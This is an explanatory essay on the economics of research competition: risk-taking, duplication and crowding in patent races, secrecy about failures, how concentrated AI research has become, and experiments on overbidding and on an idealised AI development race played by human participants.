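An example with invented numbers shows why winner-take-all competition can favour riskier projects. Two firms each expect to finish between year 4 and year 6, and one switches to a project that may finish at any time between year 2 and year 8. It wins early about as often as it falls behind, so each firm still wins half the time, but early wins are worth more because the prize arrives sooner. With a prize of 1,000 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the firm that switches gains about 38 and its rival loses 7, so society gains only 31.

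Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, instead found that competition leads firms to take too little risk, and noted that this fits conventional wisdom better than most earlier theory did. Cabral attributes this to the gap between a firm's gain from research and society's, which varies from case to case.

Spillovers can create such a gap. If they are larger for very good results, the result in Dasgupta and Maskin's example can reverse. Suppose the winner keeps only half of any value above 5. Switching to the range from 3 to 6 is still worth 0.22 to society, but now only 0.19 to firm 1. If the switch costs 0.20, the firm will not make it, although society would benefit.

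Having more rivals also makes gambling more attractive. With two firms, neither takes the 10% chance of 9, because playing safe is worth 2.33 and the gamble only 0.9. As more firms join, each one's share of the safe contest shrinks, but the first firm to gamble can still expect 0.9. Playing safe is worth 0.97 to each of five firms but only 0.81 to each of six, so with six firms at least one will gamble. This is why the twenty researchers took long shots so readily. Firms in a small race may take too few long shots, even if firms in a crowded race for the same prize do not.

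### What happens when the winner gets a larger share

Winner-take-all competition may make competitors take more risk than they would if the runner-up also got something, even if they take less than society should want. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies contests in which each player can choose any probability distribution of results, at a cost. For a broad class of cost functions, giving the top finishers a larger share of a fixed prize total makes results better on average but also riskier.

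The all-pay auction, in which the party that spends most wins, is a simple special case. With three rivals and a single prize of 1,000, each spends 333 on average, but spends less than 250 half the time and more than 667 about 18% of the time. If the winner instead gets 667 and the runner-up 333, each still spends 333 on average, but nobody spends more than 667. If the quality of a result grows with the square of spending, the occasional large efforts under winner-take-all make average quality about 35% higher.

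Whitmeyer concludes that in patent races, each firm's chance of having made the breakthrough by any given date is at least as high as would be best for society. So firms that can freely choose the whole distribution of dates pay to finish sooner across that distribution, rather than simply accepting a greater chance of finishing late in exchange for a greater chance of finishing early.

If taking risks carries no penalty and has no limit, it can even replace effort. According to *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), a 2002 model by Hvide predicts that competitors in winner-take-all tournaments will take as much risk as they can and make no effort. When luck dominates the result, working harder barely changes the odds of winning. Research is unlikely to reach this extreme, because a long-odds project usually takes work before it can succeed.

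### When a competitor is behind

The rivals considered so far started level. A competitor who has fallen behind has an extra reason to gamble. Late in an ice-hockey match, for example, a losing team may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. In an analysis by Asness and Brown, reported in Chance's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play*, two equal teams each have a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Removing the goalkeeper raises the team's chance to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.3%.

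This is a bad trade on average. But for a team one goal down with a minute left, it raises the chance of scoring the next goal in time from about 4% to about 10%. The chance of conceding the next goal rises from about 4% to 22%, which matters little because a team gets no points whether it loses by one goal or two.

In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) analysed a continuing race in which two players control how variable their progress is, but not its average speed. Each player's payoff rises with its lead, between a minimum and a maximum. A leader close to the maximum has little to gain from moving further ahead and a lot to lose from being caught, while the opposite is true of a follower close to the minimum. They found that patient players play it safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when the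 race is close, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

The follower in a race may accept worse average progress in order to take more risk. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a contest in which competitors can make steady progress, try a risky move, or drop out at any time. The follower always prefers the risky move, however poor its average return, until it is so far behind that it drops out. The leader avoids risky moves that are worse than steady progress on average. But if the risky move is somewhat better than steady progress, the leader may use it when the follower is about to drop out, to try to end the contest.

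A firm can also take on risk by choosing a different path from its rival. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) examines two firms choosing between research paths, one slightly more promising than the other. A firm that is far behind cannot catch up by copying the leader, because the two would succeed or fail together. It therefore takes the less promising path more often than the leader does, and on average the gap grows. Cabral compares this to a race between two sailing boats, where the leading boat tries to stay on the same course as the one behind.

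A follower's gamble can benefit society. Suppose the leader is sure to produce a result worth 5, and the follower can choose either a certain 4.5 or a 10% chance of 8 and otherwise nothing. The safe project is worth far more on average, but it adds nothing for society, which would use the leader's result anyway. The gamble adds 0.3 on average. But the follower expects to collect 0.8 from it, because a win also takes the 5 that the leader would have earned. If the gamble costs 0.5 more than the safe project, the follower will still choose it, even though society will be worse off on average.

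Real competitors do not always behave this way. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* cites a 2003 study by Taylor, which found that when mutual-fund managers had interim reviews, those who were ahead took more risk and those who were behind took less.

### Why many scientists play safe

Funding agencies often complain that scientists propose too few risky projects, although science rewards whoever is first. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains this with a model in which other scientists can see a researcher's results but not how hard the researcher worked or how risky the project was. When a project fails, they can't tell whether the researcher took a sensible risk or did very little. To encourage hard work, the scientific community has to give greater rewards to researchers who publish than to those who don't, and this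 also punishes those whose risky projects fail.

In their numerical example, a researcher chooses an effort *e* and a risk *r*, both between 0 and 1. The chance of getting a publishable result is e × (1 − r), and a published result is worth *r* on average. Expected scientific output is therefore

e × r × (1 − r),

which is highest, at 0.25, when the researcher makes full effort and takes a risk of one half. Effort is costly to researchers, and they dislike uncertain rewards. Under the reward scheme they would choose for themselves, they work less hard and take less risk, and output falls to about 0.203.

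Larger rewards for major discoveries could restore output to 0.25, but they would leave the researchers worse off, because more of them would have little to show for their work. The researchers would be best off if everyone could see how hard they worked. The community could then reward them equally whether or not a project succeeded, and they would have no reason to avoid risk. Gross and Bergstrom show that this works even if the community cannot see how risky a project is.

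The model treats scientists as identical and gives each of them a single project. Gross and Bergstrom's proof that researchers take too little risk covers only the case where effort affects the chance of publishing but not the quality of what gets published. They expect the result to hold more widely and give an example in which it does. The result applies best to individuals and small teams, since colleagues can see how much work goes into large projects such as a space mission or a particle accelerator.

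Optimism can offset some of this caution. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models entrepreneurs whose projects rise and fall at random, although each believes that their own tends to improve. They stop when a project has fallen too far below its best point, and keep the best result so far. Optimists tolerate larger setbacks, so they search longer and get better results on average, but those results are also more unequal.

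If entrepreneurs care only about their own results and expect their projects to improve at half the rate at which searching costs them money, the model predicts that they will spend 92% more on searching than realists. Their discoveries will be about 39% better on average and also 39% more spread out, but after costs they will end up about 15% worse off. Society might still benefit if the discoveries have large enough spillovers.

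Risky research can also spread without anyone choosing it, because successful laboratories train the people who found new ones. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated a community of 100 laboratories, each equally likely to start out conservative or risk-taking. Conservative laboratories succeeded 80% of the time and earned 1 unit of credit per success. Risk-taking laboratories earned more per success but succeeded less often, at widely varying rates. In one set of simulations, about a third of them could never succeed and the best succeeded 18% of the time.

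In each round of O'Connor's simulation, the oldest laboratory in a random group closed, and a student from the laboratory with the most credit in another random group founded its replacement. O'Connor ran each simulation 1,000 times, for 1,000 rounds each. When a risky success earned 10 units, risky and conservative laboratories took over equally often, although the risky ones earned only about 0.5 units per round on average and the conservative ones 0.8. When a risky success earned nearly 16, which made the averages equal, risky laboratories took over every time. Most risky laboratories did badly, but the few laboratories with the most credit, whose students founded the new ones, were usually risky.

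When O'Connor made competition fiercer by drawing larger groups of laboratories, only the very best could found new ones, and these were even more likely to be risk-takers. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that competition for academic jobs makes science more conservative. O'Connor's results show that it could instead make science riskier by favouring risk-takers as founders of new laboratories, even if it makes individual scientists more careful.

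The advantage depends partly on whether students can repeat their advisers' success. Documenting salamanders, for example, is easier for a student to repeat than a discovery like Einstein's theory of relativity. In simulations with a reward of 7 units per risky success, risk-taking spread more often when students inherited their adviser's success rate, and conservative science tended to dominate when they did not. O'Connor also warns that young researchers have little time to publish before they need a job, which could favour safer projects, and that the simulations leave this out.

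## Why do rivals crowd onto the same line of research?

In the earlier example, when twenty researchers each took a separate long shot, their best result averaged 6.42. If all twenty had bet on the same idea, and it had worked either for everyone or for no one, the best result would have averaged 0.5.

Economists call projects correlated when they tend to succeed or fail together, usually because they rest on the same idea. Rivals in a race often choose projects that are more correlated than is best for society. They can also crowd onto one problem and neglect others that are nearly as valuable.

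### Why a team stays close to its rival

Suppose two teams are working on a problem whose solution is worth 1,000, both to the winner and to society. The standard approach has a 30% chance of working. If it works, it works for both teams, and each has an even chance of finishing first. An unusual approach costs the same but has only a 15% chance of working, whether or not the standard one does.

| | Both use the standard approach | One team switches |
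|---|---|---|
| Expected winnings of the team that could switch | 150 | 127.5 |
| Expected winnings of its rival | 150 | 277.5 |
| Chance that somebody solves the problem | 30% | 40.5% |
| Expected value to society | 300 | 405 |

If a team switched, the research would be worth 105 more, but the team would lose 22.5, so it doesn't switch. Its rival would gain 127.5, because the rival would usually have the standard approach to itself. Dasgupta and Maskin explain that when a team moves away from its rival, the rival is more likely to succeed if the team fails. Society wants this, but the team isn't rewarded for it.

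Each team gains from having an approach of its own, but it would switch to the unusual approach only if that approach had at least a 17.6% chance of working. Society would gain from the switch even if the chance were 1%, because in this example a second team on the standard approach adds nothing.

More rivals make switching more attractive. If ten teams share the standard approach, each expects only 30, and one of them will leave for an independent approach with a 4.1% chance of working. Crowding therefore partly limits itself, although teams still leave later than would be best for society.

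Dasgupta and Maskin prove two general versions of this result for a race between two teams. They place possible projects along a line, with the standard approach in the middle and more unusual ones towards the ends. Projects closer together are more highly correlated. In Proposition 2, results can vary in quality, unusual projects cost more, and the winner collects the full value of its result. In Proposition 3, a project either succeeds or fails, all projects cost the same, and unusual ones are less likely to succeed. In both cases, the teams choose projects that are too close together.

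The proof of Proposition 3 also shows that the gap between the teams' choices and society's depends on how much a team earns when both succeed. A team copies its rival's approach only if that amount is large enough. In the example, it is 500 on average. If competition between two successful teams reduced it to 100 each, staying with the standard approach would be worth 30 and switching would be worth 109.5, so the team would switch and the problem would disappear.

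Crowding can also make a race cheaper. Under Proposition 2, teams stay too close to the standard approach partly because it costs less, so they may spend too little on research even though they duplicate each other's work. This is one reason Dasgupta and Maskin do not conclude that competition always leads to overinvestment.

They were also cautious about the historical evidence. Some duplication is worth having, so Merton's multiples alone don't show that researchers chose projects that were too similar. They called it a "tentative conclusion" that there is too much duplication. Still, they thought the most important lesson of their paper was that academics are less like lone wolves than one might expect, and work on projects that are far too similar.

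### Two researchers and two problems

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, teams choose between approaches to a single problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani ask how researchers divide themselves between different problems. Their model has a fixed number of researchers, so anyone who starts work on one problem has to leave another. Whoever solves a problem in this model receives its full value to society.

Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems, H and L, worth z_H and z_L, with H worth more. A researcher working alone on either problem has a chance *p* of solving it. If both work on the same problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is *q*, which is less than twice *p*.

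Suppose one researcher is already working on H. If the other joins, each has an equal chance of winning, so the newcomer expects ½ × q × z_H. Working alone on L would bring in p × z_L. Both researchers therefore choose H if

½ × q × z_H ≥ p × z_L.

Society has to compare totals. Two researchers on H produce q × z_H on average, while one on each problem produces p × z_H + p × z_L. Putting both on H is better only if

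(q − p) × z_H ≥ p × z_L.

The left-hand side of this condition is what the second researcher adds. In the market condition, the left-hand side is the second researcher's expected winnings, some of which the first would otherwise have won.

Let H be worth 3 and L be worth 1, and let *p* be 0.1. If the two attempts are independent, *q* is 0.19. But suppose both researchers would use the same idea, which has a 12.5% chance of being sound, and each has an 80% chance of making it work if the idea is sound. Each still has a 10% chance of success, but *q* is only 0.12.

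| | Independent attempts | Attempts that share an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of two researchers solves H | 19% | 12% |
| What the second researcher expects to win on H | 0.285 | 0.18 |
| What the second researcher adds on H | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| What the second researcher would win and add on L | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Choice in the market | Both on H | Both on H |
| Best choice for society | Both on H | One on each |

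When the researchers' attempts are independent, the market allocates them efficiently. The second researcher reduces the first's expected reward by only 0.015, because both succeed just 1% of the time. If they rely on the same idea, the reduction is 0.12, eight times as much. Both still work on H, which gives society an expected 0.36, less than the 0.40 it would get from splitting them.

Low odds alone cause little duplication. If two attempts are independent and each will probably fail, they will rarely both succeed, so the second is nearly as useful as the first. Good odds are more likely to make the second attempt redundant. If each researcher had an 80% chance of solving either problem, both would still choose H, but society would do better with one researcher on each problem, even though the attempts are independent.

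Researchers lose this protection when their attempts are correlated. If two researchers share a long-odds idea, the second succeeds mostly in cases where the first does too, and cannot help if the idea is wrong. The difference grows with the number of researchers. Ten independent attempts at these odds have a 65% chance of solving H, but ten attempts that share the idea have at most a 12.5% chance.

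### Many researchers and many problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani extend the argument to a large number of problems. In the market, researchers move between problems until the average return per researcher is the same on all of them. Society would do best if the last researcher on each problem added the same amount. These two allocations differ whenever crowding reduces the usefulness of an extra researcher more on some problems than on others, as it usually does.

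Suppose each researcher independently has a constant hazard rate λ, as firms do in Loury's model, and let *r* be the discount rate. The market then puts this many researchers on a problem worth *z*:

(r / λ) × (z / z₀ − 1),

where z₀ is the value below which nobody works on a problem. The best number for society has the same form but uses a square root, and its cutoff, s₀, is lower:

(r / λ) × (√(z / s₀) − 1).

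Suppose 270 researchers have three problems to choose from. Each researcher has a 1% chance per year of solving the problem they work on, and the discount rate is 10%.

| Value of the problem | Researchers in the market | Best number for society |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 40 |
| 400 | 76 | 90 |
| 900 | 183 | 140 |

The most valuable problem should have the most researchers, but the market draws too many to it. A further problem worth 30 would attract nobody, even though society would benefit if someone worked on it.

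The loss here is small because the extra researchers on the top problem still speed up its solution slightly. The market's allocation is worth about 1,260 and the best one about 1,280. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that, for one common pattern in which a few problems are worth far more than the rest, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the market's.

They find much larger losses when researchers can move to new problems after one is solved. Society has a reason to be patient, since a valuable problem that nobody solves today can still be solved later. Competitors rush to it anyway because somebody else may solve it first.

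In their example, solving problem H is worth 3 and solving problem L is worth 1. One researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem in a given period, and two together have a 1/2 chance. With one period, putting both researchers on H is as good as splitting them between H and L. With two periods, splitting them at first is better, producing 2.55 on average instead of 2.50. But a researcher who moved to L would expect only 0.90 over the two periods, compared with 1.25 for staying on H.

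Moving between problems also costs money. When someone solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to find a new one and learn about it. Suppose the least valuable problem that anyone works on is worth 100, another is worth 900, and moving costs each researcher 8. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers keep joining the better problem until there are 100 of them. When one succeeds, moving them all costs 800, which is the entire advantage of the better problem. If moving cost only 4 each, 200 researchers would join and the total cost would still be 800.

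Competition therefore uses up the extra value of every good problem, and research as a whole is worth no more than if everyone worked on the least valuable problem. Using estimates of patent values, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the market might achieve only 28% of the best possible value, falling to 17% as the cost of switching between problems approaches zero.

These are rough estimates and depend heavily on the assumptions. If switching problems takes no resources, the loss disappears, because everyone can work on the best problem and then go on to the next. The model also assumes that the arrival of new problems doesn't depend on which ones researchers solve. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that solving a good problem may reveal other good ones, which would reduce the harm from solving it too early.

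### Why patents do not correct the direction

Stronger patents can help if inventors receive too little of the value they create. But in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, inventors already receive all of that value and still crowd onto the same problems, because no one holds a patent until a problem is solved, after the crowding has happened. Someone who owned a highly valuable unsolved problem would hire fewer researchers than competition draws to it, partly because the problem would keep its value if left for later.

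General tax breaks for research don't help either, since they leave companies to choose the direction. Bryan and Lemus (2017) also point out in *The direction of innovation* that a policy to correct the direction of research must account for inventions that companies could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes usually depend only on the inventions companies actually make.

### When a valuable problem attracts too few people

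The most crowded problem is not always the most valuable. Hopenhayn and Squintani define a "hot" line of research as one with a high expected return, which may be high because the problem is easy or cheap to work on. They discuss a 2020 model by Lee in which a valuable problem attracts too few researchers because it is harder than the alternative.

Suppose ten researchers, working independently, each choose between an easy problem worth 1, which each has a 50% chance of solving, and a hard problem worth 10, which each has a 2% chance of solving. A researcher working alone would expect 0.5 from the easy problem and only 0.2 from the hard one. In the market, five researchers choose each problem. Society would do best with two on the easy problem and eight on the hard one, which would raise the total expected value from 1.93 to 2.24.

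A third, fourth or fifth researcher on an easy problem adds little because somebody else will probably solve it anyway, whereas researchers on a hard problem rarely make each other's work redundant. Bryan and Lemus likewise find that firms race towards easy but less valuable discoveries, although firms sometimes choose difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value. A famous and difficult discovery may therefore attract too few researchers, despite a very large prize, if related work offers quicker rewards.

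### How the number of rivals affects variety

Fewer competitors would mean less duplication, but they might also try fewer ideas. In 1998 the US Department of Justice blocked a merger between the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that would have left the military with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) reports that officials worried mainly that the merger would reduce the diversity of approaches to innovation. They were less concerned about the amount of money spent, since most of it came from the government.

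Letina models a problem that only one of many approaches will solve. Each approach is equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to try. Each firm can try as many as it likes. Several firms try the cheap approaches, fewer try the more expensive ones, and possibly none try the most expensive. A merger can reduce both the duplication and the number of different approaches tried, unless it also makes the merged firm more efficient.

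By contrast, stronger competition to sell the resulting product leads firms to duplicate each other less and try more approaches, because they earn less when several of them have the innovation. In the earlier example, a team likewise left the standard approach once a shared success was worth only 100.

Duplication also has a benefit in Letina's model that the simpler examples leave out. If two firms find the solution, they compete for customers, who then pay less. Even so, Letina finds that in a large class of markets where firms sell identical goods, they always try too few approaches to reducing production costs.

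Mergers may still improve the direction of research in other ways. *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2019) studies firms that divide their effort between two projects with different profits and social value. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani's summary, firms put too much into the more profitable project and too little into the one society needs more. A merger reduces the first problem but not the second.

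### Dead ends that rivals keep secret

Rivals may also work on the same idea because they don't know it has already failed. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2013) model two firms that begin on a risky line of research, which may be a dead end, and can later switch to a safe line that is worth less. Everyone can see a success, but each firm keeps its failures and current activities secret.

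A firm that finds a dead end moves quietly to the safe line, hoping to finish there before its rival arrives. The rival may spend years finding the same dead end. The firm will hide its failure if the safe line has any value, however small, but would have no reason to if the line were worthless.

Secrecy can also make a firm give up on a good idea. When it hears nothing from its rival, the rival may simply not have found anything yet, or it may have found a dead end and left. Let μ be the initial probability that the risky line is good, and λ the rate at which the rival makes discoveries. After *t* years without news, the firm should put the probability at

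μ / (1 + (1 − μ) × λ × t).

If a firm initially gives the risky line a 50% chance of being good and its rival makes a discovery every two years on average, that estimate drops to 33% after two years without news from the rival and 25% after four. In Akcigit and Liu's model, the firm that makes discoveries more slowly eventually switches to the safe line, even though the risky one may still be good.

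If the firms shared what they knew, the best plan would be for both to work on the risky line until one of them learned whether it was good, and then move to the safe line. So in this model it isn't wasteful for both firms to work on the same line. Waste occurs when one firm continues after the other has found that the line is worthless, or leaves because it wrongly suspects this.

Akcigit and Liu argue that such secrecy is common in drug development, where companies separately discover that similar compounds are toxic or ineffective. It also happens in pure science. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, and published an old paper every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing.

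### How concentrated is AI research?

Papers at AI conferences have shifted rapidly towards language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of that year's total.

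The number of papers on other topics, those without such a keyword, nearly doubled from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,100 in 2025. Because the whole field was growing, AI research doesn't fit the assumption of a fixed number of researchers very well. But some older topics stalled. At ACL, a major conference on language processing, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been roughly flat since 2022.

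The share of papers about language models depends greatly on the counting method. Khanbayov and Kurban labeled only about a tenth of the papers at ACL in 2025 as "large language models". *LLLMs* (2025), a survey that used a language model to classify papers, put the share of ACL papers related to these models at over 75% by late 2024. Much of the difference is probably because a paper can use or study a language model without having the term among its main keywords.

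Concentration also varies between fields. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that work on language models was dominant in language processing, much less common in computer vision, and rarest in theory.

The trend towards similar topics began before ChatGPT. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025 in five disciplines. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike from 2015, while papers in physics and mathematics did not. They attribute the growing similarity to researchers gathering around areas such as deep learning (many-layered neural networks) and later generative AI. The trend seems to have slowed slightly since 2021.

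These studies show that AI researchers have converged, but not that they have converged too much. Language models are a broad topic, and two papers about them may address unrelated problems and succeed or fail independently. Some researchers also study the models to find their weaknesses, and according to *LLLMs*, about a third of papers on language models dealt with their limitations. Paper counts also leave out unpublished work, including much of what frontier labs do and what neolabs do on other methods.

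There is some evidence that variety is valuable because people can't easily predict which topics will become important. Diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, were almost absent from the five conferences before 2021 but accounted for about 2,100 papers in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to identify such topics early from patterns in earlier publications. Of the topics their method flagged, 27% went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of all topics. The method did twice as well as picking at random, but almost three-quarters of the topics it flagged didn't surge.

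### Did researchers expect scaling to work?

In early 2025, many AI researchers doubted that scaling, the most popular approach, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes how the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 24 experienced researchers to assess the future of the field. They drew on a survey with 475 responses. TechSpot reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

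If so many researchers doubted scaling, why did so much effort go into it? Crowding is one possible explanation.

However, most survey respondents were not the ones placing the largest bets. About 67% worked in universities, according to The Decoder, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the corporate share as 19%. When asked to choose, only 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly, while 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits.

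Scaling could still be a reasonable choice even if its chance of success is low. The survey result doesn't show that respondents thought any other approach had better odds, and larger language models could be very useful without amounting to AGI.

The survey records what researchers expected in early 2025, and progress since then has made it much weaker evidence against scaling. Developers have kept training larger language models, and have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to teach them to reason at length and carry out long tasks. The resulting systems are far more capable than those available when the survey was done.

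It is harder to say whether the doubters were wrong, because the question was about scaling current approaches, and people can disagree about whether the newer training methods are part of those approaches or additions to them. Either way, the progress makes it less likely that the field has crowded onto a dead end.

But rivals can duplicate each other's work even when their shared approach succeeds. In the example with two teams, the second team on the standard approach added nothing, whether or not the approach worked. If several companies use similar methods to build similar models within a few months of each other, the later companies may do little more than lower prices and make the models arrive somewhat sooner. Judging whether too many companies are scaling language models requires knowing how much progress would slow if one of them tried something else, which neither the survey nor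 the paper counts measure.

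## What do experiments and past races show?

Nobody knows how much effort would be best for AI research, so nobody can tell whether a race wastes effort. In a laboratory, experimenters write the rules, so they can work out what rational rivals would do and what would be best for the group. They then pay volunteers according to how well they do and see how they behave.

### Spending on a prize

Most of these experiments use the simplest Tullock contest, in which each player's chance of winning equals that player's share of total spending. Millner and Pratt published the first in 1989. Pairs of people competed for $8, and theory predicts that each will spend $2. On average they spent considerably more, and some spent far more than others.

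Many researchers have since found the same thing. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) compared 30 such studies, and in 28 of them people spent significantly more than theory predicts. The median excess was 72%, and across those 28 studies it ranged from 10% to 256%. In several studies, participants lost money on average.

An excess of 72% matters more in a larger contest, where the predicted total is closer to the full value of the prize. Two rivals are predicted to spend half that value between them, so the excess raises their total to 86%. Four are predicted to spend three quarters, so it raises theirs to 129%.

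The excess also tends to grow with the number of players. Sheremeta reports an experiment by Lim and colleagues that compared three group sizes. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Players | Predicted total, as a share of the prize | Excess over the prediction | Actual total, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

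The groups of nine spent almost three times what the prize was worth, which rational rivals who cared only about money would not do.

Some of the excess probably comes from mistakes, which don't always cancel out. Suppose theory predicts that a player will spend 22.5, but the rules allow up to 60. Someone who picks a number at random will spend 30 on average, or 20 if the limit is 40. Sheremeta tried both limits with groups of four competing for a prize of 120. Average spending was 29.3 with the higher limit and 21.0 with the lower one. The two studies that found no significant overspending also had low limits. However, Sheremeta set the limits by giving people different amounts to spend, so those with the higher limit were also richer and may have felt freer to spend.

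People also seem to value winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds of contests for a prize of 120, Sheremeta offered participants one more with a prize of zero, in which they would still lose whatever they spent. More than 40% spent something. They also tended to spend more when the prize was 120, although the correlation was modest, at 0.31. If the value of winning itself counts as part of the prize, these people were competing for more than 120, and some of their apparent overspending was reasonable.

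Theory is better at predicting how spending changes than how high it is. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that participants generally spend more in total when the prize is larger or there are more players, as theory predicts. They spend less when luck matters more, and weaker players spend less against stronger ones.

Overspending also depends on the type of contest. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) covers three types. People overspend in all-pay auctions, as they do in Tullock contests. But Sheremeta notes that average effort is close to the prediction in rank-order tournaments, where performance depends on effort and luck, and the best performer wins.

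The experiments give a reason to think that real rivals may spend more than the models predict, but they do not show that research races attract too much spending. Spending in a Tullock contest affects only who wins, so nearly all of it is wasteful by design, whereas spending on research also helps to solve the problem.

### Running a patent race

A few experiments resemble research more closely because they give players a finish line. In Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), 94 people ran 470 races in pairs. In each round, each player could invest nothing, pay 0.2 for 1 point, or pay 0.8 for 2 points. If both invested, each also received a bonus point, representing knowledge spilling over from the other. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20, which the players split if they tied.

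If both players start from zero, the pair does best when both go slowly. Each then gains two points per round, including the bonus, and they finish after eight rounds at a total cost of 3.2. But each is afraid of losing to a faster rival, so theory predicts that both will invest at the higher level, finish after six rounds and spend 9.6. The prize is 20 either way, so they keep 10.4 between them, 38% less than the 16.8 they would have kept by going slowly.

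Theory predicts that if one player starts at least two points ahead, the other will give up immediately. The leader can then go slowly, and the pair loses nothing.

| Starting points | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 38% | 27% |
| 2 and 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 4 and 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 8 and 8 | 17% | 14% |
| 10 and 8 | 0% | 10% |
| 12 and 8 | 0% | 6% |

Players wasted less than theory predicts when they started tied, and more when one started ahead. Kassab and Xie suggest that players in tied races wasted less because one often pulled ahead, which eased the competition. In uneven races, followers were slow to give up. Players who were two points behind still invested at the higher level 61% of the time, compared with 73% for players who were two points ahead. More than half of followers stopped investing only when they were four points behind. Most of the followers' effort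 achieved little, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

The players' choices moved closer to the predictions in the second half of each session, so inexperience explains part of the waste. Companies don't get to run the same race ten times, so the early rounds may be the better guide to their behavior.

An older experiment also found that followers kept going. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) tested a model in which progress depends partly on luck and leaders should invest more than followers. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The model also predicted that a widening gap would turn the race into a near-monopoly, but this did not happen. People invested more as they made progress, whether or not the theory predicted they would, and Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

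Rivals can sometimes avoid racing, at least for a while. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate on their research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who did not, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the end of the race.

Kassab and Xie's experiment measures waste directly, because the best possible result for each pair is known. But the prize in their game is worth the same whenever it arrives. Racing from zero costs the pair 6.4 more than going slowly and saves two rounds. If each round saved had been worth more than 3.2 to society, racing would have been better.

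### Deciding whether to enter

The number of competitors in those experiments was fixed. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo let people decide whether to compete. They announced how many places a market had, and everyone chose at the same time whether to enter. The entrants who ranked high enough to get a place shared $50, while every other entrant lost $10. If there were five more entrants than places, the entrants as a group broke even.

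In some rounds chance decided the ranking, and in others it depended on a skill test that people took after making their choices. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill, so the entrants earned less. The difference was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have considered how good they were, but not that the others had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect.

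A research race attracts the same kind of people. Someone who was the best student in every class may enter a race where all the other entrants were too. When teams overestimate their odds, they keep entering past the point where the average team breaks even. In the earlier example, when teams doubled their estimates, the number of entrants roughly doubled.

The experiment is good evidence that overconfidence can cause entry, because only the method of ranking differed between the two kinds of round. But some participants may have enjoyed a test of skill more than a lottery. The experiment also can't show how much excess entry overconfidence causes in science or industry, where an extra entrant may find something the others would have missed.

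### An AI race between two people

Competitors can also waste the value of a race by taking too much risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid slightly more.

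The race lasted at least five rounds. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was that player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10% for one group of participants, 60% for another and 90% for a third.

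The rules make unsafe development tempting even when it is bad for both players. If both always choose safe development, they tie and each expects to earn 59 units. They also tie if both always choose unsafe development, and each then expects 61 units when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%.

Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, the race lasts nine rounds, and one player makes a single unsafe choice while the other makes none. The player who made the unsafe choice finishes half a step ahead and wins the full 100. One unsafe choice in nine carries a 10% risk of a setback, so that player can expect about 99 units. The rival gets less than 9.

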